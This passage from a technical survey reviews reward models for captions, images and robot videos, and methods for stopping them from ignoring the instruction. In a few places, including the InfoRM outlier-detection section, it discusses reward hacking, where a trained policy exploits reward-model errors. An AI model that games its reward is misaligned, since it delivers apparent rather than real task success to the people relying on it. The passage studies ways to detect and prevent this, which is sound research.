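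The scorers were more useful for some questions with definite answers. On 500 hard questions, a majority vote among the 8B policy's answers was 66.8% accurate, and the 2B edit-trained scorer raised this to 77.6%. A judge without any training, which picked the answer to which the 2B model assigned the highest probability, reached 76.0%, so the edits contributed little. On the standard benchmarks MathVista and MMMU, majority vote beat the scorer by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

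### Retraining on the policy's errors

If the score ranks captions by how unlike the negatives they are, as the log ratio suggests, one remedy is to use negatives that resemble the policy's mistakes. Automatic checkers labelled the policy's candidates as right or wrong. For captions, the checker looked for mentions of objects absent from the image, and for questions it compared the answer with the known one. The researchers then trained the same kind of scorer on 3,462 pairs, each with a right and a wrong response to the same prompt.

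The captions the scorer selected mentioned an absent object less often than the policy's default captions, by 5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). A version trained on no captions from the second picture set still reduced the rate by 4.1 points on that set. The same scorer got only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, against 67.9% for the edit-trained scorer it replaced, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have kept the scorer that was worse at selecting captions.

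An important weakness of the caption result is that the same checker labelled the training pairs and measured the improvement, and it recognises only the object types in COCO's list. The selected captions may still contain wrong colours or counts, or may mention fewer absent objects because they are less detailed.

The method also worked for image generation. The policy generated 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked their objects, counts, colours and positions.

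| How the picture was chosen | Pass rate compared with random choice |
|---|---|
| 2B scorer trained on edited captions | −6.5 points |
| Scorers trained on pictures of edited prompts | +2.5 points |
| CLIP | +3.0 points |
| 8B scorer retrained on the generator's checked errors | +5.4 points |

Random choice passed 76.5% of the time, and perfect selection would have passed 95.6%. The 5.4-point gain has a wide confidence interval (0.5 to 10.3), and the retrained scorer beat the ones trained on edited prompts by only 2.9 points. As with captions, the same detector produced both the training labels and the final measurement.

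Using the scorers to train a policy gave weaker evidence. After one round of DPO on pairs chosen by an edit-trained scorer, the captioning policy's rate of mentioning absent objects fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. Pairs labelled by the checker lowered it to 41.4%, and random pairs lowered it to 41.2%. Since random pairs produced much of the reduction, the experiment does not show that better labels produced a better policy.

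### Which negatives to use

Training on edited prompts helped Su and colleagues select better pictures, but *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that training on edited captions did not help select better captions. The studies differ in many ways, including how much of the model they trained, but most notably in how closely the edits matched the test. Su and colleagues trained on relations and counts, and GenEval tests for errors of those kinds. Most of the caption edits changed colours, numbers, sizes and positions, whereas the caption test counted mentions of objects that were not in the image. Adding a false object to each caption would have matched that test more closely, and comparing the two kinds of edit directly would show how much of the failure came from the mismatch.

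A sensible first step is therefore to find the policy's errors and write edits that reproduce them. Random captions can play only a small part, since they mostly teach the scorer to match topics. In the October study, scorers trained only on word substitutions scored about 3 points higher on VL-RewardBench than those trained on the standard mixture, although their training data also left out the edits that changed a caption's length.

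The edits also need to vary in difficulty. Among the models that score generated images, the 2B version caught a swapped object 94% of the time but a changed colour, count or similar detail only 71% of the time. Averaging the two results would make it look more reliable on fine details than it is.

Where an automatic checker exists, the policy's own errors are the better source of negatives for selection, but training on edits first can still help. With the 4B model, a scorer trained from scratch on 2,400 checked pairs got 61.6% on VL-RewardBench. One that started from the edit-trained scorer got 69.0%, slightly above the 68.0% it had before. With the 2B model and its larger set of checked pairs, both scorers got 61.5%. The researchers suggest training on edits and checked errors together, or giving the scorer more than one output, but they have not tested either.

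## Robot reward models trained with altered commands

A robot reward model scores how well the robot in a video carried out a given command. Most available recordings show robots succeeding, so a model can predict the training scores without checking the video against the command. Researchers have tried to prevent this by pairing successful videos with altered commands, cutting or rewinding the videos, and swapping in movements from other tasks.

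These additions make reward models better at scoring constructed failures, and in one simulated experiment they also improved the policy. The evidence on failures that robots produce by themselves is weaker, and many robot reward models still miss small changes to a command.

### Why robot data invites the shortcut

People record robot demonstrations mainly for policies to imitate, so they have little reason to keep the failures. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) takes most of its videos from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. All of these demonstrations score 5 on the paper's scale from 1 to 5.

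A model trained only on such data could answer 5 every time and make no errors, without using the command or even the video. Adding failures solves only part of the problem. Lee and colleagues also used RoboArena, a set of human-scored good and bad attempts by policies on one type of robot. A model trained on both sources could learn to give a 5 to anything that looks like Open X-Embodiment and to score RoboArena videos by fumbles and dropped objects, which suggest failure whatever the command was.

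### RoboReward's altered commands

Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures by changing the command and keeping the video. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen3 4B, corrects the spelling and grammar of the original command.
2. GPT-5 mini, a vision–language model, receives one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
3. GPT-5 mini plans new commands that the same video would fail or only partly fulfil, with one for each score from 1 to 4.
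4. Qwen3 writes the commands one at a time, starting with the lowest score.
5. GPT-5 mini checks the commands and scores against the video. If it rejects them, the pipeline generates new ones.

The scores follow a fixed rubric:

| Score | Final state in the video |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the command |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change towards the goal |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
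| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

In one example video, a robot places a pepper in a pot on a stove. The video gets a score of 1 for the command "clean the pot on the stove" and partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper.

These are graded near-misses. The grades show how far an output falls short, which a label of "right" or "wrong" does not, but they are also more debatable. A pepper in a pot is not obviously closer to the shelf than it was before, so that video might also get a 1 under a strict reading of the rubric.

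The planning prompt has several rules that help keep the negatives fair. For example, a new command must not follow from the original one, and it must not already be satisfied when the video starts.

The pipeline also makes clipped videos, which keep the original command but stop the recording early. A clip might end while the pepper is still in the robot's gripper. Clips let the model compare different outcomes under the same command.

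The clips also pair original commands with low scores. Without them, every original command from Open X-Embodiment would come with a 5 and every machine-written command with a lower score, so wording alone might reveal the successes. But even with the clips, no machine-written command comes with a 5, because the pipeline does not look for videos that fulfil its new commands. A model could therefore learn to give a 5 whenever the command sounds original and the video looks finished, without comparing the two. Testing how well a text-only model predicts scores from the commands would show how much the wording reveals.

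### What the added examples changed

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the four- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on the full training set of 45,072 examples. Their test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples with task descriptions that do not appear in training.

The table gives the 4B model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2, and always answering 5 would give 2.0.

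| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-VL) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successful demonstrations and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus altered commands | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus altered commands and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without the added failures made the model much worse on the whole benchmark than it was before training, as one would expect if it had learned to give high scores to anything resembling a demonstration. Adding altered commands undid most of this damage, but the model outperformed the original only when the researchers also added clips. They did not try clips alone, so the results don't show how much altered commands improve a model that is also trained on clips.

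The added examples made no real difference on RoboArena, where the failures occurred naturally. The improvement on the whole benchmark came from the other data. The overall error is an average over 23 groups of videos, and the same pipeline built the test examples in 22 of them.

One human annotator reviewed each of these examples while seeing the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasoning, and the researchers discarded any that the annotator rejected. This check can remove wrong labels, but the constructed failures may still differ from the mistakes that robots make. The fall from 1.450 to 0.845 therefore shows mainly that the model learned to score the kinds of failure the pipeline constructs on new tasks.

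GPT-5 mini's results suggest that the source of the examples matters. On the 22 groups that the pipeline built, its error was 0.683, well below the 0.894 of the untrained 8B Qwen3-VL. On RoboArena, its error was slightly higher than that of the untrained model, at 0.862 against 0.847. GPT-5 mini had planned and checked the pipeline's examples, so their labels may reflect how it tends to judge.

The added examples may still help with natural failures, despite the RoboArena result. All three trained versions had already learned from 7,337 RoboArena examples, which included plenty of real failures on that robot. The method is most needed for robots whose failures nobody has recorded, so the best test would use natural failures from those robots.

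With the full training set, the 8B model reached an error of 0.665, the lowest of the 22 models that Lee and colleagues compared. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691.

### Training real robots

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They then used the 8B model to train a real robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. Reinforcement learning adjusted the random noise from which an existing policy generated its movements, with a reward given at the end of each attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

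| Source of reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The improvement over the starting policy is too large to be chance. The gap between RoboReward and human rewards is less certain, because 10 successes in 20 trials could come from a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

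The experiment doesn't show whether altered commands helped, because it doesn't include the same training with a reward model that never received them. The comparison with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, can't show this either, since that model differs from RoboReward in many other ways. The Gemini model's published mistakes also have little to do with commands. It gave a 5 to a drawer that was still closed, a 2 to one that the robot had opened, and a 5 to a monkey that the robot was still holding above the towel. Clipped videos or RoboArena's natural failures might teach a model to avoid such mistakes without any altered commands.

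In a later experiment, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026, *Robometer*) used the smaller RoboReward 4B to train a different robot on a single-stage task. Success rose from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% using their own reward model, Robometer. They report that RoboReward often gave the highest score to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts too early and reinforced the mistake. Unlike RoboReward, Robometer scores every frame, and it was trained on far more data, so the 30-point gap does not measure how well the two models use commands.

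### CounterAlign

Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison for another kind of reward model. In *CounterAlign*, they trained a reward model on mismatched commands and movements, and also trained policies without the mismatches.

The reward comes from two discriminators, which are classifiers that estimate how likely an example is to be genuine. Each receives a command $l$, the robot's current observation $o$ and a short sequence of actions $a$. The first, $D_{\text{adv}}$, learns to tell a demonstrator's actions from the policy's. The second, $D_{\text{rel}}$, learns to tell matching commands and actions from mismatched ones. The reward is

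$$r(l, o, a) = (1 - w) \log D_{\text{adv}}(l, o, a) + w \log D_{\text{rel}}(l, o, a)$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the second discriminator.

To create mismatches, a program either replaces the command with another from the dataset or replaces the actions. It picks replacements within a range of similarity to the original. Two commands count as similar, regardless of wording, if robots in the dataset made similar movements in similar scenes under each. The range has an upper limit because the same actions can suit two commands, as when a robot reaches for a bottle that could go on a rack or in a cabinet.

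The program also replaces the command and actions together, which sometimes produces a correct match by accident. Kondoh and colleagues treat these examples as unlabelled. Their training method computes the loss as if all of them were mismatches, then subtracts the part that the expected share of correct matches would contribute, with a minimum result of zero.

They tested the method on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes familiar tasks in four ways. The table gives success rates averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks. All the policies started from the same model, $\pi_{0.5}$.

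| What changed in the test | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning without mismatches | Full CounterAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 24.8% | 31.3% | 41.0% |
| Object positions | 26.8% | 37.5% | 40.8% |
| Object appearance | 86.0% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| Wording of the command, with the same meaning | 94.5% | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Adding the mismatches raised success by almost 10 points when the task changed and by about 3 points when only the positions changed. The gain was largest where the policy depends most on the command, and success with harmless rewordings did not fall. This is good evidence that mismatched training can improve a policy as well as a reward model's benchmark score.

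The comparison does not isolate the effect of altered commands, because the full method also adds false actions, unlabelled examples and some relabelled data elsewhere in training. It is also a weak test of reward hacking. The policy learned only from recorded demonstrations, with more weight on actions that received higher rewards, so it had little chance to find strange behaviour that would earn a high score.

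CounterAlign also beat imitation on all four real-robot tasks, by 5 to 25 points over ten trials per task, but the researchers did not test a version without mismatches on the robot. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with about six times as much data per task as LIBERO, the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, rose only from 3.93 to 4.03. Kondoh and colleagues suggest that the method adds less on CALVIN because its dataset is larger and more varied.

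### Rewound videos and other tasks' commands

Developers can also create examples of failure by altering the video. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a small set of demonstrations and used it to teach robots new tasks from commands alone. They report that it performed twice as well as competing methods in simulation and improved existing policies for a real two-armed robot fivefold.

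ReWiND is named for playing part of a successful video backwards. For example, a drawer that was opening now closes, and the model learns to lower its estimate of progress. Like clipping, this needs no new recordings. But a rewound video keeps its original command, so a model cannot learn from it which of two commands a video fulfils.

Robometer combines rewinding with mismatched commands. It learns to choose which of two videos better fulfils a given command. Some pairs contain a video and its rewound version, some contain a better and a worse attempt at one task, and others contain successful videos of two different tasks. For pairs showing different tasks, the command is picked at random from the two, so the correct choice depends on the command. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, which makes it harder to match a command to its video by the background.

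Liang and colleagues removed one kind of training pair at a time. Removing rewound videos hurt the model's ranking of good and bad attempts the most, and removing pairs from different tasks hurt it less. In scenes absent from training, with a mix of familiar and new robots, the full model picked the right video 97.6% of the time when the tasks differed and 82.5% of the time when two attempts at the same task differed in quality.

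They also tested the models on failures recorded on several kinds of robot, which RoboReward's own benchmark lacks. They measured how well each model's scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. RoboReward 4B scored 0.50, Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on the same data, and the full Robometer scored 0.64. TOPReward, which uses an untrained Qwen3-VL 8B to judge whether the robot has finished, scored 0.13. RoboReward's training seems to carry over to these recorded failures, although this comparison again includes no version trained without altered commands. On RoboRewardBench, the Robometer trained on RoboReward's data had a lower error than RoboReward 4B (0.75 versus 0.85).

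### Small changes to a command

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests near-misses directly. It uses successful videos of 35 tasks and measures how much each model's score rises between the start and end of a video. Each video is scored under the true command and under four altered ones, which change the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. A model passes only if its score rises most under the true command, so random scores would pass 20% of the time.

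| Model | Successful attempt scored above a failed one | True command beats other tasks' commands | True command beats four near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% |
| RynnValue 4B | 82.1% | 83.7% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.1% | 79.0% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.6% | 88.0% | 50.2% |
| Robometer 4B | 81.3% | 82.0% | 29.3% |
| RoboReward 8B | 31.3% | 28.9% | 12.8% |
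| RoboReward 4B | 28.1% | 36.0% | 9.1% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B, given one demonstration | 86.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Robo-Dopamine shows the shortcut most clearly. It distinguishes success from failure well, but the command hardly affects its output, probably because it can compare each video with the demonstration.

Robometer was trained with mismatched commands taken from other tasks, and it does well on tests that use such commands. When the wrong commands are near-misses, it passes only slightly more often than random scores would. In comparisons with one altered command at a time, it scored the true command higher 84.8% of the time when the action had changed, but only 54.3% when the object had. As with text and pictures, training the model to reject unrelated instructions did not teach it to detect small differences.

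RoboReward was trained on near-misses but still scored below random guessing, largely because of ties. It gives whole-number scores, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. The 8B model tied in 28% to 50% of the single comparisons, depending on what had changed. In the rest, it preferred the true command roughly 71% to 87% of the time. Its pass rate therefore understates what it has learned about commands, but when it ties, a robot would still get the same reward for the wrong task as for the right one.

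Lee and colleagues chose five levels because people can apply them consistently and because, in simulation, policies learned about as fast from them as from continuous scores. Flora was also trained on graded outcomes, including failed attempts and individual steps of a task. But it outputs an average of the grades weighted by their probabilities, and it had no ties on near-misses. Calculating RoboReward's scores the same way would require no retraining and would show how much of its poor result comes from rounding.

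## Auxiliary penalties on reward that does not depend on the instruction

Developers can also discourage shortcuts without adding wrongly paired examples to the training data. Some methods estimate the part of a response's reward that it would earn under any prompt, and train the reward model to reduce it. Others give less weight to preference pairs that a shortcut explains, or limit how much information about its input the reward model can retain.

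These methods have raised benchmark accuracy, but several of them only train a reward model to ignore surface features. A model that ignores surface features can still ignore the instruction.

### Estimating the prompt-free reward

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split a reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part. They were motivated by the behaviour of a released reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B. When they replaced the true prompts with random ones, the chosen response's reward margin over the rejected one stayed centred on its original value.

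This is compatible with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that recent reward models nearly always score a response highest under its own prompt, because an unrelated prompt can lower the scores of both responses equally without changing the difference between them.

For a pair of responses, let $\Delta(x)$ be the chosen response's lead under prompt $x$. Mao and colleagues define the prompt-free lead as the number $d$ that satisfies

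$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta(x) - d)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

After subtracting $d$, the model prefers neither response on average across prompts, so any remaining preference depends on the prompt. The left side falls as $d$ rises, so a binary search can find $d$ without a second reward model. The formula averages preference probabilities instead of scores because Bradley–Terry scores for different prompts have no common scale.

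In the primary-colours example with a bonus of 2, "Cyan, magenta and yellow" leads by 1 point under the subtractive question. Neither answer fits a question about passports, so the general preference for "red, green and blue" puts "Cyan, magenta and yellow" 3 points behind there. With equal weight on the two prompts, $d$ is −1, because $\sigma(2)$ and $\sigma(-2)$ average one half. For the additive question, the chosen answer leads by 7 points under its own prompt and 3 under the passport question, so $d$ is 5.

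Training then favours pairs with a small $d$. The algorithm divides each batch into low and high values of $d$, keeps a running average of the boundary, and updates the reward model only on pairs below it. Each of the other pairs can return to the pool a limited number of times. In the example, the model would train on the subtractive record and postpone the additive one, which would weaken the model's preference for "red, green and blue".

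The estimate depends heavily on how much weight the true prompt gets. In theory, each prompt's weight should be proportional to its probability of producing both responses. But a policy asked about passports would almost never list colours, so nearly all the weight would fall on the true prompt. $d$ would then equal nearly the whole lead, and the method would merely postpone pairs that the model already ranks confidently. For datasets where these probabilities are unavailable, Mao and colleagues give the true prompt a fixed weight and divide the remaining weight equally among the sampled prompts.

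### Results with selection and a trained policy

With 300,000 preference pairs, the method raised the average RewardBench score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 72% to 82%, compared with 77% for RRM. For a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the scores were 66% with ordinary training, 70% with RRM and 75% with the new method.

Mao and colleagues also used reward models trained on SHP, a smaller public preference dataset, to select responses and training pairs for DPO. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates averaged over three runs, with the length-controlled rate first and the ordinary rate second.

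| Use of the reward model | Standard | RRM | Prompt-free prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 33.2%, 42.5% | 35.3%, 38.4% | 38.5%, 45.0% |
| Best of 32 | 35.8%, 45.1% | 41.1%, 44.9% | 44.7%, 48.3% |
| Policy trained with DPO | 30.5%, 38.8% | 39.5%, 40.9% | 40.6%, 42.3% |

The policy clearly outperformed the one trained with the standard reward model, but its advantage over RRM's policy was about as large as the variation between runs. DPO also used a fixed set of responses from the starting policy, so the policy could not search for new errors in the reward model.

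A smaller experiment shows that adding records with reversed labels can make a reward model worse. Mao and colleagues took half of SHP and added a copy of each record asking for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever reversed the preference. Ordinary training on the enlarged dataset gave a RewardBench average of 46.4%, compared with 52.0% without the added records. The added records were easy to solve by length, and the model came to favour the originally rejected responses in general. Prioritisation restored the score to 51.6%, mainly by favouring the original records. The score doesn't show whether the model learned to follow the length requests.

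The method assumes that the reward is the sum of its two parts. When Mao and colleagues simulated a reward that multiplied quality by length, most pairs with a shorter chosen response still correctly got lower values of $d$. A model that rewards length only in relevant answers is a harder case. Its preference for length disappears under unrelated prompts, so $d$ can reflect that preference only through the weight given to the true prompt.

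### Predicting the prompt from the response

In April 2026, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tried to strengthen the part of the reward that depends on the prompt. They reasoned that a response that addresses a prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct it. Their method, CARP, has four steps:

1. Collect four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, three of them from different language models.
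2. Convert each response into a sparse list of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal state into many features of which only a few are active.
3. Train a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, from those features.
4. Use the decoder's error in the reward model's loss.

Several responses to one prompt should share its intent but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to disregard style. For a prompt with embedding $e(x)$ and a response from which the decoder predicts $v(y)$, the error is $s(x, y) = \lVert v(y) - e(x) \rVert^2$. The loss for a preference pair is

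$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) + k\,[s(x, y_c) - s(x, y_r)]\big)$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If the chosen response has the lower error, the added term is negative and the reward model must give that response a larger lead. With unlimited flexibility, the solution is the ordinary reward minus $k\,s(x, y)$. Subtracting the error from an ordinary reward model's score would therefore be a useful baseline.

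Expanding the square shows what this adds to the reward:

$$s(x, y) = \lVert e(x) \rVert^2 + \lVert v(y) \rVert^2 - 2\, v(y) \cdot e(x)$$

The first term depends only on the prompt and cancels. The last term measures fit between prompt and response, so it belongs to $h$. But the middle term depends only on the response, so the error measures more than fit. The embeddings of the subtractive and additive questions are also probably close together, so the error would not distinguish well between them.

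The decoder learned to discount style. It gave the original response a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It favoured the chosen response over the rejected one 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the error carries information that the human labels don't.

CARP's settings suggest that it may work largely as a filter. For the nine-billion-parameter model, $k$ is 64,000, so a difference of 0.001 in error changes the required lead by 64 points. Differences of that size appear to be common, because a cutoff at 0.005 affects about 7% of pairs. A pair has almost no effect on training when the decoder disagrees with its label, and nearly its full effect otherwise. Since the decoder agrees with only about half of the labels, a large share of the data could have little effect. Training without the pairs on which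 the decoder and label disagree would show how much of the gain comes from filtering.

| RewardBench category, Gemma 2 9B | Standard | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 63.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 89.7% | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 82.9% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| All comparisons | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |

CARP's lead over RRM is small, and Lu and colleagues chose $k$ using RewardBench results, which favours CARP. With the two-billion-parameter model, RRM scored higher than CARP over all comparisons (75.5% against 74.5%).

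Safety is a known weakness of the method. A refusal may contain little information about a harmful request, so the decoder reconstructs the prompt from it with a high error, but reconstructs it well from a dangerous answer. To limit this problem, the 0.005 cutoff turns off the adjustment when the chosen response has a much higher error than the rejected one. On the two-billion-parameter model, safety accuracy was 65.7% without any cutoff, 79.1% with the cutoff, and 83.2% with ordinary training.

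In best-of-8 selection, CARP raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.3% to 49.9% and left the ordinary win rate at 41.0%. Lu and colleagues did not use CARP to train a policy.

### Giving less weight to sensitive pairs

A simpler approach keeps the original loss but reduces the influence of suspicious pairs. In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues use fixed rules to create versions of each chosen response with different formatting, wordiness, stock phrases and similar features. Automatic checks reject versions that differ too much from the original, and edits to mathematics and code must preserve the numbers.

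Let $m$ be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, and let $m_k$ be the lead of its $k$th edited version. With $K$ edited versions, the sensitivity score is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[m_k < 0]$$

The first term measures how far the edits move the lead, and the second adds a penalty, set by $\mu$, when an edit reverses the preference. The pair's weight in the Bradley–Terry loss is then

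$$w = \max(w_{\min},\; 1 - \gamma s)$$

Liu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 and $w_{\min}$ to 0.1. If two edits lower a 2-point lead to 1.6 and 1.4 points, the average change is 0.5 and the pair gets half its usual weight. An average change of 0.9 points or more reduces the weight to the minimum of 0.1.

DynaCF raised the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 41.3% to 50.0%, and the eight-billion-parameter model's from 49.8% to 54.4%. The smaller model's new score equals random guessing, so it no longer tends to choose the more elaborate wrong answer but still can't reliably pick the right one. The smaller model's score on normal comparisons, where the styles match, rose from 74.4% to 78.2%, so the method seems to have improved more than the model's handling of style.

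The timing of the sensitivity scores matters a great deal:

| When the 4B model's sensitivity scores were computed | Hard comparisons | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Once, after a warm-up | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Repeatedly, at the lowest frequency tested | 44.1% | 70.6% |
| Throughout training (full DynaCF) | 50.0% | 73.1% |

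Before training, the reward model has not learned which responses to prefer, so its reaction to an edit is a poor guide to the shortcuts it will later use. Liu and colleagues conclude that weights based on these reactions suppress useful pairs. Scores from just after the warm-up also go out of date as the model changes.

DynaCF never changes the prompt, and its first term measures only how much an edit changes the chosen response's score, because the rejected response is the same in $m$ and $m_k$ and its score cancels. Suppose a model always preferred "red, green and blue" and the edits did not affect its scores. On the additive record, where that answer is the chosen one, the sensitivity score would be zero. On the subtractive record, where the model ranks the wrong answer first, the second term would add $\mu$, so the record that could correct the model's preference would get less weight.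 DynaCF could also suppress a correct judgement. If the prompt asks for a table, a good reward model should lower its score when an edit removes the table, but DynaCF would then give that pair less weight.

### Reward models that ignore the picture

Reweighting can also target a missing input. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) used three preference datasets to train reward models that receive a picture, a question and an answer, then trained versions without the pictures. On new examples from the same datasets, the text-only versions scored 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5%, nearly as high as the full models' 87.1%, 100% and 87.0%.

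The perfect score came from POVID, a dataset whose rejected answers contain inserted false details. Those details often had little to do with the question, so a model could recognise them without the picture. When the full model trained on POVID judged pairs from one of the other datasets, its accuracy fell to 47.8%, slightly below chance.

To counter this, Li and colleagues train a text-only reward model alongside the main one. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the main model's loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the text-only model's loss, the main model's loss gets the weight

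$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

If the main model scores the two answers equally, its loss is 0.69. The weight is then 0.75 if the text-only model scores the worse answer 2 points higher, and 0.15 if it scores the better answer 2 points higher. Training therefore concentrates on pairs whose ranking is hard to predict from the text alone. Developers discard the text-only model after training.

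Average accuracy across datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy within the training dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Li and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers on three benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. MMHal-V, which tests for invented details, has a different scale from the other two.

| Training data | MM-Vet: standard → reweighted | LLaVA-Bench: standard → reweighted | MMHal-V: standard → reweighted |
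|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
| POVID | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

In three of the nine comparisons, selecting with the standard reward model gave worse answers than no selection. Selecting with the reweighted version gave better answers than no selection in all nine, although sometimes only slightly.

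The text-only model still receives the question, so this method encourages use of the picture but not the question. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the text-only model with other partial models, such as one that receives only the image. For reward models that ignore the instruction, the natural choice would be a partial model that receives only the response. Pairs it ranked correctly would then count for less.

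### Information bottlenecks

An information bottleneck limits what a model's internal representation can retain. Miao, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to reward models in *InfoRM* (2024). If $Z$ is the representation from which the model computes its reward, the quantity to maximise is

$$I(Z; \text{preference label}) - \beta\, I(Z; \text{input})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours information that helps predict which response people chose. The second, with weight $\beta$, penalises everything the representation retains about the prompt and response. Together, they are intended to make the model discard irrelevant details of style.

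But information counts as relevant here if it helps predict the training labels. If the longer of two responses wins 80% of the time, knowing which is longer provides 0.28 of the one bit needed to identify the winner. A bottleneck therefore tends to keep that information unless the representation already contains a better predictor.

The objective also does nothing specific to preserve information about the instruction. If the responses alone predict the labels, the model can discard the difference between "subtractive" and "additive" without worsening the first term. As in RRM's causal argument, the objective cannot distinguish a shortcut from the right judgement if the two agree on every training record.

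A 2025 successor applies the bottleneck to policy training as well. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were usually outliers in InfoRM's representation. They measure how far a response lies from those of the starting policy, allowing for the normal spread in each direction:

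$$D^2 = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

where $z$ is the response's representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's representations. During reinforcement learning, they penalise large distances. They also track the share of responses that a statistical test marks as outliers, which can tell developers when to stop training.

Miao and colleagues report the outlier pattern across four language models and 15 datasets. However, the distance measures how unusual a response is, not whether it follows its instruction. If the bottleneck has discarded the relevant part of the prompt, a normal-looking answer to the wrong question will not be an outlier.

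Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, criticise InfoRM because general compression cannot guarantee the removal of any particular bias. Their method, DIR, penalises mutual information with a named feature $b$, such as which response is longer:

$$I(\text{predicted preference}; \text{prompt and responses}) - \lambda\, I(\text{predicted preference}; b)$$

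A small network learns to predict $b$ from the reward model's internal state, and the reward model learns to make that prediction harder. Unlike a penalty on correlation, this can remove curved relationships, such as a preference for medium-length answers. Li and colleagues report that DIR reduced biases towards length, format and flattery and improved the policies trained with it.

In practice, the penalty is stricter than the formula because it removes information about $b$ from the reward model's whole internal state. This also limits the predicted preference, which cannot contain more information about $b$ than that state does. If the penalty removed all information about which response was longer, the model could not reward responses for following the instruction "use as few words as possible".

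A later related method, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), splits the reward model's internal state into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second network tries to predict the reward from the other part, and training changes that part to make the prediction fail. The aim is to confine length and flattery to the unused part. The researchers report better policies than with competing methods. However, the preference labels still determine what counts as relevant.

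### Invariance and sensitivity

These methods mix two properties that need separate definitions. A reward model is invariant to surface features if its score stays the same when only the style of a response changes:

$$R(x, \tilde{y}) = R(x, y) \quad \text{whenever } \tilde{y} \text{ differs from } y \text{ only in style}$$

It is sensitive to the instruction if a change in the instruction changes which response wins, whenever it should:

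$$R(x^A, y^A) > R(x^A, y^B) \quad \text{and} \quad R(x^B, y^B) > R(x^B, y^A)$$

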